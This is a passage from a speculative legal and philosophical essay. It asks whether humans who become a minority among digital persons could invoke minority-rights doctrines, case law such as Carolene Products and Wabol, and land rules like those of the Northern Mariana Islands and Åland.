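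Recognition as a minority brings modest rights. Article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights bars states from denying members of minorities the right to enjoy their own culture, practise their religion and use their language. It does not mention legislative seats or vetoes, but it can protect a way of life that depends on the land. In *Poma Poma v. Peru* (2009), an Aymara woman complained that the state had diverted groundwater and dried out the pastures where her family raised alpacas. The UN Human Rights Committee ruled for her and held that such a project needed the community's free, prior and informed consent. A plan that made farming impossible for all humans would be a much larger interference of the same kind.

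If humans had minority rights, someone would have to decide who was human. The UN Human Rights Committee considers both a person's own sense of belonging and objective facts. Sandra Lovelace, who grew up on a Maliseet reserve in Canada, lost her legal status as an Indian by marrying a non-Indian man. The Committee decided in 1981 that she still belonged to the minority because she had been born and brought up on the reserve, had kept her ties there and wanted to maintain them. A woman who uploaded her mind and went on living among her biological family could make the same argument. But the Committee has also let Sweden restrict reindeer herding to members of Sami villages, even though this disadvantaged an ethnic Sami who was not a member, because the restriction was necessary for the group's survival. Humans could perhaps use that reasoning to keep uploaded people off protected farmland,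 but they would have trouble denying that those people belonged to the group.

### Discrete and insular minorities

American constitutional law has no general definition of a minority. Courts instead use tests to decide when to distrust a law because of the people it burdens. The best-known test comes from *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938), in which the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on shipping skimmed milk with added vegetable fat across state lines. The Court thought judges should normally leave such economic questions to legislatures. But in the fourth footnote, Justice Harlan Stone suggested that prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities" might disrupt the political processes that usually protect minorities, and that courts might then have to examine a law more closely.

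Humans would be discrete, because their bodies make them easy to identify. They would also be insular if they lived mostly among themselves while digital persons dealt with one another inside data centres. The missing element is prejudice, since a digital person can vote for cheap electricity without disliking humans.

*San Antonio v. Rodriguez* (1973) offers humans another way to qualify for special protection. Parents in a poor, mostly Mexican American school district challenged Texas's use of local property taxes to fund schools, which left their schools with less money than those in richer districts. The Supreme Court ruled against them by five votes to four. It described a group that deserves extraordinary protection from the majority as one with special disabilities, a history of purposeful unequal treatment, or extreme political powerlessness. Because the Court joined these criteria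 with "or", a literal reading would allow humans to qualify through powerlessness alone.

Later judges have usually weighed these criteria together with others. A federal appeals court held in *Windsor v. United States* (2012) that a lack of political power was not strictly necessary, which gives more weight to past discrimination. Judges also ask whether the group's defining trait is immutable. If anyone could upload, a digital citizen might argue that humans remain biological by choice. Humans would reply that nobody should have to give up something so central to who they are, and that an upload might not be the same person.

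*City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985) is the most discouraging American case for humans. A Texas city had required a special permit for a group home for 13 people with intellectual disabilities. The Supreme Court refused to treat such people as a specially protected class. It reasoned that they differed from others in relevant ways, and that laws passed to help them showed they could attract lawmakers' attention. The Court added that lacking direct control of the legislature could not be enough by itself, because this is true of any minority and judges would then have to distrust much ordinary social and economic legislation.

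All of this could apply to humans. Their needs would differ from those of digital persons in ways that matter to policy, and being 1% of the electorate would not count as powerlessness in the Court's sense. Any subsidy for human food or clean air would be further evidence that they did not need judges to protect them. The group home still won, because the Court found that the permit rule rested on irrational prejudice and so failed even the lenient standard that applies to ordinary laws. The fusion plan would probably survive that standard, because wanting more energy is rational.

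The law professor Bruce Ackerman doubted that the footnote identified the right groups. In *Beyond Carolene Products* (1985) he argued that, other things being equal, being discrete and insular is an advantage in democratic politics. Members of a compact group know one another, so they can organise easily and put pressure on anyone who leaves the work to others. If they live close together, they can also win local seats. Ackerman was more worried about groups that are anonymous or diffuse, such as gay people who concealed their orientation, or the poor.

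Humans voting as a bloc would decide any question on which digital persons were almost evenly split. They could use their 10 billion votes to support a digital party on a matter they cared little about, such as the tax on memory chips, if it promised to keep the fusion plants off the Earth. On Ackerman's view, compact minorities get what they want through bargains like this, so a court would be wrong to treat humans as helpless. His argument is weaker if the digital majority is rarely divided on energy, or if digital persons are even better at organising than humans. A million copies of one person start out with the same opinions and memories, so they could agree on a candidate faster than most human parties could.

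Humans might gain little even if a court accepted them as a protected class. Under *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a law that harms one racial group more than another does not trigger strict review unless the legislature intended the difference. The fusion statute would not mention humans, and the legislature would intend only to generate electricity. Strict review also applies to laws that favor a minority. In *City of Richmond v. J.A. Croson* (1989), the Supreme Court applied it to a city's rule that set aside 30% of the value of construction contracts for minority-owned firms, and struck the rule down. If judges treated the division between humans and digital persons like race, they would review a law that reserved land for humans as strictly as a law that took land from them.

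Humans might be better off failing the test in some circumstances. Legislatures may help people with disabilities without meeting a strict standard because the Court in *Cleburne* declined to give them special status. A sympathetic digital legislature would be just as free to help humans, but an indifferent one would be free to neglect them.

### Vulnerable groups in European law

The European Court of Human Rights is less concerned with intention. In *D.H. v. Czech Republic* (2007), it heard the case of 18 Roma pupils from Ostrava whom the authorities had placed in special schools for children with learning difficulties. By the pupils' figures, a Roma child in Ostrava was 27 times as likely as a non-Roma child to be placed in one. The official tests did not mention ethnicity. A smaller panel of judges had rejected the complaint in 2006, but the Court's Grand Chamber upheld it by 13 votes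 to 4.

The judges said that the history of the Roma had made them a vulnerable minority in need of special protection. They allowed statistics to establish a presumption of discrimination, which the government then had to rebut. They also gave little weight to the parents' consent to the placements, because they doubted that members of a disadvantaged community, many of them poorly educated, had been able to judge the consequences. It is unclear how much the outcome depended on vulnerability, since a presumption based on statistics could help other groups too. But the case shows how humans might challenge the fusion plan without proving that anyone meant to hurt them. The broader principle, according to Levrat, is that treating people in different situations the same way can itself be discrimination.

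*Alajos Kiss v. Hungary* (2010) concerned the right to vote. Kiss had manic depression and was under partial guardianship, and the Hungarian constitution denied the vote to everyone under guardianship. The Court normally gives states wide discretion over election rules, but it held that they have less discretion and need very weighty reasons when a restriction falls on a particularly vulnerable group that has suffered considerable discrimination in the past. Hungary could not justify a blanket ban that ignored each person's ability to vote. The ban affected 0.75% of people of voting age, which the Court considered significant.

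A rule that no software may vote would resemble the Hungarian ban quite closely, so Kiss's case may be more useful to digital persons than to humans. Kiss won the same vote as everyone else, which humans in the fusion vote would already have.

Vulnerability does not always change the result. In *Chapman v. United Kingdom* (2001), the Court accepted that Gypsies were in a vulnerable position and deserved some special consideration, but it ruled by 10 votes to 7 that the authorities could stop a woman from living in a caravan on her own land. It went further in *M.S.S. v. Belgium and Greece* (2011), where it described asylum seekers as a vulnerable group and held that Greece had subjected an Afghan asylum seeker to degrading treatment by leaving him destitute on the streets of Athens for months. Judge András Sajó disagreed that asylum seekers were a vulnerable group, partly because they had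 not historically been victims of prejudice in the way the Roma had. The majority's approach would suit humans better, since it allows a group to count as vulnerable because of its present situation.

### Powerlessness without a history of mistreatment

Sajó's objection exposes the weakest part of the human claim. Humans may become politically powerless, but digital persons have never enslaved them, expelled them or barred them from voting. Digital persons, however, might have a history of mistreatment by humans. In *Vulnerable digital minds*, Ziesche (2025) suggests, for example, that outdated minds might face deletion, and that people might force simpler ones to work or deny them the memory and processing power they need. *Ten arguments for digital minds governance*, a blog essay, adds brainwashing to the possible wrongs and predicts that most people will regard digital minds as outsiders,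 at least for a time.

If a society went through such a period before giving digital persons the vote, digital persons would have a history of purposeful unequal treatment, and many of the people responsible would be biological humans. Digital persons would not necessarily lose their claim to special protection by becoming a majority. In *Frontiero v. Richardson* (1973), four justices of the US Supreme Court acknowledged that women were not a small and powerless minority, but still thought that laws disadvantaging women deserved strict review because of a long history of discrimination. The Court later adopted an intermediate standard for sex.

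How much the lack of a history of mistreatment weakens humans' case depends on why that history matters. If special protection is meant to make amends to past victims, humans have no claim and might well be the ones who owe amends. But past mistreatment can also serve as evidence that ordinary politics keeps failing a group. Carolene Products fits this reading better, because Stone was concerned with broken political processes. Humans could offer other evidence of the same failure, such as the fact that digital voters, who don't breathe, have little reason to think about air. A court that insisted on a record of past harm would also be unable to protect humans from a measure like the fusion plan, because they would have that record only once the Earth had become uninhabitable.

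Even if digital persons accepted this, those who remembered being property might see a special legal status for their former owners as a continuation of the old order. Before agreeing to safeguards for humans, they would have reason to ask for their own, such as a ban on deletion that no human could waive.

### What vulnerability justifies

Legal tests mostly determine which groups qualify, while philosophers have looked more closely at why vulnerability should create duties at all. In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), Robert Goodin argued that people have special responsibilities towards anyone whose interests depend heavily on their actions, and that these responsibilities are stronger the more their actions can affect those interests. On this account, a parent's duty to a child comes from the child's dependence and needs no promise or contract.

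Goodin's principle would apply even to digital persons created after any agreement with humans, because their duty would come from their present power to help or harm humans, not from a promise. It applies equally to humans who can switch digital persons off.

He also explained that dependence becomes open to exploitation when one side is much stronger, the weaker side needs something the stronger side supplies, the weaker side cannot get it elsewhere, and the stronger side can grant or withhold it as it likes. Removing any of these conditions would help. Suppose digital taxpayers fund the cooling systems that keep human cities habitable. Extra votes for humans would reduce the difference in strength. Humans could also own the cooling systems, so that they no longer needed the majority to supply cooling, or have a legal right to the service that officials could not refuse. These last two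 remedies would give humans no power over anyone else's life.

Vulnerability is thus a much better argument for help than for political power, just as a patient's illness entitles them to treatment but not to run the hospital. It can justify some power when the help is revocable. If the digital majority could repeal the right to cooling whenever it became expensive, humans would depend on the discretion of voters instead of officials. They would then have a reason to demand a veto over that repeal, though not over other laws.

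The legal theorist Martha Fineman would object to singling out humans. In *The Vulnerable Subject* (2008), she argued that vulnerability is a universal and constant part of having a body, and that calling particular groups vulnerable stigmatises them and makes everyone else appear self-sufficient. She wanted states to build institutions that make all citizens more resilient. Fineman wrote about human bodies, but digital persons are physically vulnerable too. A power cut could stop a million of them at once, and a corrupted file could destroy one permanently. Her approach would favour neutral rights, such as a right for every citizen to the physical conditions they need to go on living, including air for humans and electricity for digital persons.

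This seems the fairest starting point, although it leaves open how to resolve conflicts between the two guarantees, such as the one in the fusion vote. A general right to the means of life cannot resolve them if one group wants luxury computing and calls it a necessity. Judges and legislators will have to compare the claims, and most of them will be digital.

Catriona Mackenzie, Wendy Rogers and Susan Dodds distinguished several sources of vulnerability in a 2014 collection of essays. Inherent vulnerability comes from basic features of embodied life, such as the need for food. Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances, such as losing a job or living in a flood zone. They called situational vulnerability pathogenic when it results from abuse, prejudice or injustice, or from a measure meant to help people that leaves them worse off.

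The distinction affects how long protection should last. Humans will always need to breathe, so a right to air has no end date. Their lack of political allies is situational, so a special seat in the legislature that made sense in a hostile period might be hard to defend once parties friendly to humans were winning elections. A digital person whose owner is allowed to delete them has a pathogenic vulnerability, and the remedy is to abolish the ownership. Humans could also acquire a pathogenic vulnerability if the majority treated its duty to protect them as a reason to govern them.

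### The ward and the guardian

In the late 1820s, Georgia passed laws extending its authority over Cherokee territory, despite treaties between the Cherokee Nation and the United States. The Cherokees asked the US Supreme Court to stop the state. In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), Chief Justice John Marshall described them as a "domestic dependent nation" whose relation to the United States resembled that of a ward to a guardian. The Court held that it could not hear their suit because they were not a foreign state. A year later, in a different case, it ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. The federal government nevertheless drove the Cherokees west in 1838 and 1839, and by a common estimate about 4,000 of them died.

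Later judges used the comparison to justify federal power. In *United States v. Kagama* (1886), the Supreme Court reasoned that the tribes' weakness, which the federal government had done much to cause, gave that government a duty to protect them and, with the duty, power over them.

In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court held that the power allowed Congress to override a treaty. An 1867 treaty barred the United States from taking any more of the reservation shared by the Kiowas, Comanches and Apaches unless three-quarters of the adult men signed. Congress later opened about two million acres to settlers under an agreement that lacked enough valid signatures, and Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued to stop it. The Court held that Congress had full authority over tribal property as the tribes' guardian, and presumed that Congress had acted in good faith.

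The signature rule was a group veto, and it failed because the party it restrained also decided whether it applied. A digital majority with a guardian's powers could set aside protections for humans in the same way, even with good intentions. It might move humans away from coasts for their safety, sell farmland they managed inefficiently, or conclude that they would be better off uploaded. Humans under guardianship could also lose the vote. The Arizona Supreme Court ruled in 1928 that Native Americans on reservations could not vote because they were "under guardianship", and it did not reverse itself until 1948. Hungary disenfranchised Kiss on the same ground.

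Protection does not have to be imposed, however, as wardship was on the tribes. According to the United Nations guide, the 2007 Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples requires states to consult indigenous peoples to obtain their free, prior and informed consent before starting development projects that might affect them. Other minorities have only a more general right to take part in decisions. In the United States, the Indian Self-Determination Act of 1975 lets tribes take over federal programmes and run schools or clinics themselves. The government's duty as guardian has even supported a right that others do not share. In *Morton v. Mancari* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a hiring preference for Native Americans at the federal agency that administers Indian affairs. The Court treated the preference as political rather than racial because it went to members of tribes with their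 own relationship to the government.

Humans could copy parts of this design by writing the terms of their own protection, choosing the judges who hear disputes about it and administering the money. But consent has to be meaningful. The Roma parents in Ostrava signed the forms without understanding much of what they were agreeing to, and humans bargaining with much cleverer digital persons might understand as little. Independent advisers and a right to withdraw after a few years would help. Ten billion people would also disagree among themselves. If three-quarters of them approved an agreement that opened the Arctic to fusion plants, the people who lived there would be a minority within the minority and would need protection from other humans.

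## Land protections for small peoples in the Northern Mariana Islands and Åland

Humans could not point to a history of mistreatment by digital persons, but Will Kymlicka's case for group rights does not depend on one. He argues that a minority can be at an unfair disadvantage even if its members have the same legal rights as everyone else and nobody has wronged them. His argument supports reserving land for a small people, which several places already do. In the Northern Mariana Islands, a US commonwealth in the western Pacific, the right to own land depends on ancestry. In Åland, a Swedish-speaking island province of Finland, newcomers can gain that right by living there and speaking Swedish.

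### Kymlicka's argument from equality

Kymlicka set out the argument in *Liberalism, Community, and Culture* (1989) and revised it in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995). He starts from the liberal belief that people should be able to choose how to live, and to change course if they decide they chose badly. Their culture gives them the options. A young woman can decide to become a nun or a navigator only if her society has convents or boats and the people around her understand what such a life is for. A secure culture is therefore useful whatever a person wants, much like income or freedom of speech. Eamonn Callan's *Kymlicka on Cultural Rights and Liberalism* explains that Kymlicka thought liberal philosophers had relied on this good without acknowledging it, which hid the position of minorities who might lose it.

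Kymlicka illustrated the disadvantage with two ships, one much larger than the other, whose passengers are about to settle an empty island. Everyone has the same amount of money, and they bid for the island's resources by computer before landing. They then discover that the ships carry different nations. Everyone got what they bid for, but the people from the smaller ship are scattered among the larger nation. To work and raise children in their own language, they would have to buy neighbouring plots, an expense the larger nation doesn't have. They would also be outvoted on which language the schools use.

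Kymlicka takes from Dworkin the view that justice should make up for disadvantages people did not choose, but not for expensive tastes. Being born into a smaller nation is one such disadvantage, and external protections make up for it by removing some things from the open market and from majority vote. If only members of the smaller nation may own land in a valley, the larger nation cannot buy it up, however much money it has.

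The argument also limits such rights. A group that already owns most of the land has no disadvantage to correct, which is why Kymlicka denies that his reasoning would have justified apartheid. The argument does not support internal restrictions either, because they take away the ability to choose that the rights are meant to protect.

Kymlicka reserves self-government for indigenous peoples and national minorities, which have what he calls a societal culture, a set of shared institutions covering school, work, worship and leisure, usually in one territory and one language. In his view, immigrants get weaker rights, such as exemptions from dress codes, that help them take part in the society they have joined. They chose to leave their old society, so they cannot expect the new one to recreate it for them.

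### Objections from Waldron and Barry

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected in a 1992 essay that people need cultural materials but not a whole culture of their own. He described a man of Irish descent in San Francisco who eats Chinese food, wears Korean clothes and listens to Italian opera on Japanese equipment. This man has plenty of options, and they come from many cultures. Waldron concluded that propping up a minority culture is unnecessary and may stop it from adapting.

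Kymlicka replied that the man in San Francisco lives in a single societal culture, that of English-speaking America, which has absorbed things from all over the world. Borrowing opera is very different from losing the schools, courts and workplaces that operate in one's own language. Some people move to another society and flourish, but the move is hard, and Kymlicka thinks it unfair to expect it of minorities when majorities never have to make it.

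Brian Barry, a British political philosopher, rejected the idea that equality requires special treatment. In *Culture and Equality* (2001), he argued that opportunities are equal when everyone has the same options. On this view, a law requiring crash helmets leaves a Sikh as free to ride a motorcycle as anyone else, even if he decides not to because he wears a turban. The legislature should apply the law to him too or, if the law is not worth having, repeal it for everyone. *Rethinking Liberal Multiculturalism* (Boucher, Guérard de Latour and Baycan-Herzog, 2023) summarises his further arguments that people should bear the burden of adjusting their way of life to just laws, and that a state that has favoured the majority's culture should withdraw the favour instead of extending it to others.

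Kymlicka answers that a state can do without an official church but cannot stay out of culture, because its courts and schools must use some language. How it draws provincial boundaries and whom it allows to settle within them also affect which groups end up outnumbered. This is a good reply about language, but it applies less obviously to land, which a government could simply let people buy and sell.

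Callan objects that much of the argument's appeal comes from Kymlicka's favourite example, the indigenous peoples of Canada, who suffered land theft, coercive schooling and broken treaties as well as being outnumbered. If Canada could put those wrongs right, it is unclear how much disadvantage would remain for a cultural right to correct. Humans among digital persons would be a clearer test because nobody would have stolen anything from them, so any disadvantage they had would come entirely from being few.

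### The land rule in the Northern Marianas

The indigenous peoples of the Northern Marianas are the Chamorros and the Carolinians. From 1947 the United States administered the islands as a United Nations trustee, with a duty to protect the inhabitants against the loss of their land. In 1975 the United States and the islands agreed on a Covenant that made the islands a self-governing commonwealth under US sovereignty. The Covenant required the Commonwealth to restrict long-term interests in land to people of local descent until 25 years after the trusteeship ended, and allowed it to keep the restriction after that. The trusteeship ended in November 1986, so the Commonwealth has kept the restriction voluntarily since late 2011.

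Article XII of the Commonwealth's constitution allows only people of Northern Marianas descent to own land outright. Others may lease it, originally for up to 40 years and since 1985 for up to 55. The first definition of descent required US citizenship or nationality and at least one-quarter Chamorro or Carolinian blood. Anyone who was living in the islands by 1950 and had been a citizen of the trust territory counted as full-blooded. Children also qualified if a person of Northern Marianas descent adopted them before they turned 18.

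The Northern Mariana Islands began a guest worker programme in 1983 and, according to Samoa News' *CNMI pushes back against US birthright citizenship bill*, have relied heavily on foreign labour since. The population grew from about 17,000 in 1980 to about 69,000 in 2000. Most of the newcomers came from the Philippines and China to work in garment factories, hotels and private homes. By 2000, about a quarter of residents reported only Chamorro or Carolinian ancestry.

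These workers threatened the islanders' land less than one might expect from their numbers, because they had little money and, not being US citizens, could not vote. The islanders wrote Article XII mainly to keep out rich investors, who were few. The islanders also elected the government, which ran its own immigration system until 2009. Many foreign workers have lived there for decades with no realistic path to citizenship. The islanders were therefore a minority that was vulnerable to investors but dominant over its own workforce.

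Humans could easily end up in both positions. In the world of the fusion vote, a rule that only humans may own farmland would protect them from a majority with more money and more votes. If humans passed the same rule while digital persons had no vote, humans would become landlords over a workforce that could not buy farmland or change the law.

### Why the land rule survived and the voting rule fell

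The leading case on Article XII arose from a lease that Filomenia Wabol Muna granted in 1978 to Philippine Goods, a company that could not own land in the islands. The lease ran for 30 years with an option to renew for another 20, ten years more than Article XII allowed. Concepcion Wabol later became the owner and sued to void the lease, after the company had paid rent for almost seven years and made extensive improvements. The company argued that Article XII violated the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

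An equal protection challenge to the Northern Mariana Islands' land restriction failed in *Wabol v. Villacrusis* (1992), an amended version of a 1990 opinion by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states and Pacific territories. The judges called the restriction race-based but held that equal protection did not apply to it, because only fundamental constitutional rights apply automatically in territories that Congress never intended to become states. They concluded that a right of equal access to land would be "impractical and anomalous" in the islands, because land was scarce, was the people's only significant asset, and was the basis of family life. They also reasoned that the islands would not have joined the United States without the restriction, and that the United States had promised to protect the islanders' land. The judges added that the Bill of Rights was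 not intended "to operate as a genocide pact for diverse native cultures".

*Wabol* offers less support for Kymlicka than this language suggests. The court concluded that it did not have to decide whether Article XII treats everyone as equals, and remarked that the company's complaint about the rule's loose fit would have had substantial force in an equal protection case. One of the court's main reasons also depended on the islanders' bargaining power, because they could refuse political union.

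In 1999 the islanders tried to protect Article XII with a constitutional amendment that let only people of Northern Marianas descent vote on changes to it. A 2011 statute set up a registry and an identity card for these voters. John Davis, a qualified voter without that ancestry, sued under the Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids denying anyone the vote because of race. He won in a lower court, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the ruling in *Davis v. Commonwealth Election Commission* (2016).

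The court followed the US Supreme Court's decision in *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000). Only descendants of people living in Hawaii in 1778 could vote for the trustees of a state agency that ran programmes for Native Hawaiians. Harold Rice, a rancher whose family had been in Hawaii since the nineteenth century, challenged the rule. The state argued that it was sorting voters by ancestry, not race, and that the rule was only meant to make the voters the same people the trustees served. The Supreme Court held that ancestry can be a proxy for race, and was one here. It called the idea that citizens of one race are better qualified to vote on certain matters a "demeaning premise". Native American tribes may limit their elections to members because the law treats them as semi-sovereign, but Hawaii's trustees held public office in a state that belonged to all its citizens.

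In *Davis*, the court held that *Wabol* did not exempt the Commonwealth from this reasoning, because the Covenant makes the Fifteenth Amendment apply in the islands as it would in a state. The judges also thought limits on owning land were very different from limits on voting to amend a constitution. A change to Article XII affects everyone who lives in the islands, whether or not they may own land there. The Ninth Circuit later reached the same result in *Davis v. Guam*, which concerned a plebiscite on Guam's political status open only to "Native Inhabitants of Guam".

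If these rulings applied to humans, a legislature could reserve land for them but could not let them alone decide whether to keep the reserve. That would be a serious weakness, since a digital majority could repeal the reserve at the next election. The islanders have been fortunate so far. The *Memorandum Decision and Order* that the U.S. District Court for the Northern Mariana Islands issued in Davis's favour in May 2014 opened that November's vote on who counts as a person of Northern Marianas descent to every qualified voter. Voters approved *House Legislative Initiative 18-1* (Commonwealth Election Commission, 2014), which replaced the one-quarter requirement with "some" Chamorro or Carolinian blood and so let families keep land when their children and grandchildren married outsiders. But the foreign workers still had no vote, so the result is little evidence of how a group with 1% of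 the electorate would fare.

### Islanders who want to sell

Article XII restricts islanders as well as outsiders. If a hotel company would pay $1 million for an islander's beachfront plot, but no buyer of local descent can offer more than $200,000, the law costs the owner $800,000. Banks may also lend less against land they cannot keep or sell freely. Kymlicka acknowledged in *Multicultural Citizenship* that indigenous land systems limit how much members can borrow, and treated this as an unfortunate by-product of protecting them from outsiders.

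Article XII keeps outsiders from buying land by stopping islanders from selling it to them. In *Wabol*, the Ninth Circuit called the rule "paternalistic" because it keeps the inhabitants from giving up their "cultural anchor" for short-term gain. The rule is therefore both an internal restriction and an external protection, and Kymlicka's argument supports only the external protection.

A better defence than paternalism is that the restrictions solve a collective action problem. Each owner might prefer $1 million to a plot of land, but also prefer an island where local families still own the land to one where everyone has sold. A rule that binds everyone can preserve local ownership when one family's refusal to sell cannot, in the same way that a fishing quota can leave every crew better off.

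This defence requires the islanders to want the rule, and there is some evidence that they do. The Saipan Tribune's *House kills Article 12 initiative* reports that the Commonwealth's House of Representatives rejected one attempt to amend Article XII by 14 votes to 2, the day after residents had testified, some of them ripping up copies of the proposal. According to the Saipan Tribune's *Let NMD landowners make decisions on their lands*, Senate President Jude Hofschneider later proposed removing the restriction so that owners of local descent could fully exercise their property rights. The Saipan Tribune's *Move to amend Art. 12 shelved* reports that he set the proposal aside after most witnesses at three hearings opposed it. Aldan's *A reminder for all CNMI leaders* defends Article XII as a protection that his elders fought hard for and wrote into the islands' terms of union with the United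 States. However, people who attend hearings are not a representative sample, and an owner who has lost a large sale because of the rule may not want to argue against it in front of the neighbours.

Another proposal would keep the restrictions on ownership but make leases more valuable. Erediano's *Legislative initiative to extend land lease terms to 99 years* describes Senator Manny Castro's plan to raise the 55-year limit to 99. Landowners would receive a fixed annual rent and a share of the tenant's revenue or profit, and the parties would review the terms at least every 20 years. This would recover part of the owner's $800,000, but the family would also lose the use of the land for three or four generations.

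Human farmers would face a similar temptation. A hectare of wheat might bring in $1,000 a year. Covered in solar panels, it might produce 700 megawatt-hours of electricity, worth $28,000 at $40 per megawatt-hour, and digital persons would want the power. A farmer who sold could live very well and buy food from someone else, but that option disappears once most other farmers have sold too. A ban on selling farmland to digital persons, like Fiji's ban on selling most indigenous land, could therefore benefit the people it restricts.

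The lease in *Wabol* also shows how a land rule can endanger tenants. Article XII makes an unlawful lease void from the start. In a footnote, the judges admitted that this seems to invite landlords to force tenants to renegotiate by threatening enforcement, although a tenant may be able to recover the cost of improvements. If the tenant ran a data centre hosting a million digital persons, the landlord could threaten to have them all switched off. A human land reserve would have to give such tenants secure leases and time to move, or it would let humans dominate digital persons.

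### Åland's right of domicile

Most of Åland's roughly 30,000 inhabitants speak Swedish, compared with about one in twenty of Finland's 5.6 million people. After Finland became independent, most of the islanders wanted to join Sweden. The League of Nations left the islands under Finnish sovereignty in 1921, but Finland had to guarantee the islanders' language and help them keep their land.

Åland now protects its land mainly through the right of domicile. Under the Autonomy Act of 1991, holders may own land and houses in Åland, and vote and stand in elections to its parliament. Children get the right if either parent has it. A newcomer with Finnish citizenship can apply after living there for five years, and must show an adequate knowledge of Swedish. Someone who moves away normally loses the right after five years. People without the right can ask the provincial government for permission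 to buy a particular property.

Åland's language and residence rule suits Kymlicka's argument better than an ancestry rule does. If the purpose is to keep a Swedish-speaking society going, a nurse from Helsinki who has learned Swedish and joined that society has the same interest in it as someone born there. An ancestry rule like the one in the Northern Mariana Islands would exclude her however much she learned. Åland's rule still has drawbacks. The nurse could not vote for the provincial parliament in her first five years, and a resident who never learned Swedish might live there for forty years without that vote.

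In Åland, the protected group also has a veto over changes to its own protection, which is close to what *Davis* denied the Northern Marianas. Finland can change the Autonomy Act only if Åland's parliament agrees by a two-thirds majority, and only people with the right of domicile elect that parliament. But anyone in Finland can join the group by moving to Åland and learning the language, and the veto leaves the rest of Finland free to govern itself.

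Åland's land rule works only if few newcomers qualify at once. Roughly a third of Åland's residents were born elsewhere, and most arrived gradually enough to learn Swedish from their neighbours. If a million Finns moved there and passed the language test in the same year, the rule would do little to protect the existing islanders.

### Whether humans share one culture

Kymlicka's argument covers humans as a group only if they share a societal culture, which is doubtful. Humans speak about 7,000 languages and have no shared school system or parliament. The Northern Marianas put two peoples with different languages into one protected class, but those peoples also share a few small islands and a government. A protected class of all humans would stop digital buyers from acquiring Saipan's beaches but would let in every human investor, including the hotel companies, so Chamorros would still need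 Article XII.

Digital persons might have a strong claim to human cultures. An AI trained on a vast amount of human writing could know Swedish and the islands' history better than many Ålanders. An emulation of a Chamorro fisherman would remember his grandmother's stories and how to throw a net. It would be odd to reserve land to protect Chamorro culture and then exclude him but admit a Norwegian. Writing leaves out much of what people learn by living together, but an AI that worked in Åland's schools and offices for five years would pick up some of it.

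Humans and digital persons might still grow apart. Digital persons who ran very fast and dealt mostly with one another could develop institutions that humans were unable to follow. Humans would then resemble a national minority, because the majority would have left the culture they used to share. Callan discusses two examples of cultural change. Quebec transformed its churches, schools and politics in the 1960s, but its institutions held together and people could still plan their lives. In China's Cultural Revolution, the institutions broke down, although the population remained. Humans could hardly object to every change that digital persons brought, but they would have a strong complaint if their schools and workplaces stopped functioning.

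Even then, a cultural right might give humans very little. In *Equal Recognition* (2014), the political theorist Alan Patten revised Kymlicka's approach so that it doesn't promise any culture's survival. As Boucher and colleagues describe his view, a state should give each group a pro-rated share of recognition and leave its members to shape their own culture. With 1% of the population, humans would presumably receive about 1%. That share seems fair for public broadcasting, but 1% of today's cropland is about 16 million hectares, which would feed 80 million people out of 10 billion at a fifth of a hectare each.

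Humans might want to give digital persons the weaker rights of immigrants, but they could not justify this by saying that digital persons chose to immigrate, because digital persons would not have left another society to come to this one. Kymlicka, in *The Ethics of Membership in Multicultural Societies*, distinguishes the rights of every person, such as the right not to be enslaved, from the rights of members of a particular society, such as the right to settle and vote. A tourist has only the first kind. Digital persons would be more like the children of Saipan's guest workers, who were born in the only society they know. Kelvin Rodeo, a writer and one of those children, told Samoa News that ending citizenship by birth there would create "a second generation of second-class residents". Humans could also claim land because they were here first, but that is a different argument from Kymlicka's.

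### Food, air, space and slow time

An argument based on the human body avoids most of these problems. It follows the same steps as Kymlicka's but replaces culture with food, air, space and enough time to make decisions. Humans need these for any kind of life, and they did not choose to need them. Digital persons could outbid and outvote humans on all four.

Waldron's objection does not apply to this version, because a person cannot put together a substitute for oxygen from several sources. Barry's objection is also much weaker against it. He distinguished someone who cannot drive because of a disability from someone whose religion forbids driving, and thought that only the disabled person lacked the opportunity to drive. The need to eat is much more like the disability, at least for humans who doubt that they would survive uploading.

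Callan questioned how much a right to culture adds for people who already have liberty and education. His doubt is more serious for land, because a right to human-owned land may add little to a universal right to the means of life. A digital government could own the fields and deliver the food. But owning the fields, like owning the cooling systems of human cities, would make humans less dependent on the majority. A legislature can cut a food budget quickly, but it would have to seize the farms of ten million farmers to stop them from growing food.

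Bodily needs also limit how much land humans can claim. Ten billion people with a fifth of a hectare of cropland each would need 20 million square kilometres, about 13% of the Earth's land. Homes, pasture and wilderness would add to this, but the total would still depend somewhat on need. Article XII, by contrast, covers all private land in the islands. A similar rule for the whole planet would let the 1% of citizens who are human decide where every server and power station on land could go, leaving most digital persons to live at the discretion of human landlords.

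Air needs a different kind of rule from land because nobody can fence it off. Humans could own every farm on Earth and still lose their crops to the heat from fusion plants at sea. A neutral limit on heating or pollution would protect them better than land ownership.

The human need for slow decisions is the hardest to accommodate. If digital persons lived a thousand times faster than humans, 30 days of legislative debate in their time would take 43 minutes in human time. Most humans would learn of a new law only after it had passed. If the law required 30 calendar days instead, digital persons would experience a delay of 82 years. That delay might be justified for a decision to heat the planet, which humans could not reverse or escape, but it would be intolerable for a dispute over who may delete whom inside a data centre. A right to slow decisions should therefore cover only laws that affect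 human bodies or the places humans live.

### Whether a digital person could qualify

Until a 2014 amendment, children with no Chamorro or Carolinian ancestry could join the protected group in the Northern Marianas through adoption. A similar rule for humans would admit a digital child raised by a human couple. A strict rule of human descent would exclude that child while perhaps admitting an emulated billionaire who had not needed food for decades. It would also invite the objection that succeeded in *Rice*, that ancestry was a proxy for a forbidden classification.

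Åland's language and residence test would be too easy for digital persons if a law copied it literally. Most could learn a human language almost at once. Five years of residence would take five calendar years, or only 44 hours if the law counted the subjective time of someone living a thousand times faster. If a trillion digital persons then qualified, humans would have no more protection than before. This might be acceptable if the aim were only to protect culture, since the newcomers would have joined it. But it would be disastrous for humans' physical needs, because digital persons who spoke perfect Swedish could still have no use for wheat fields.

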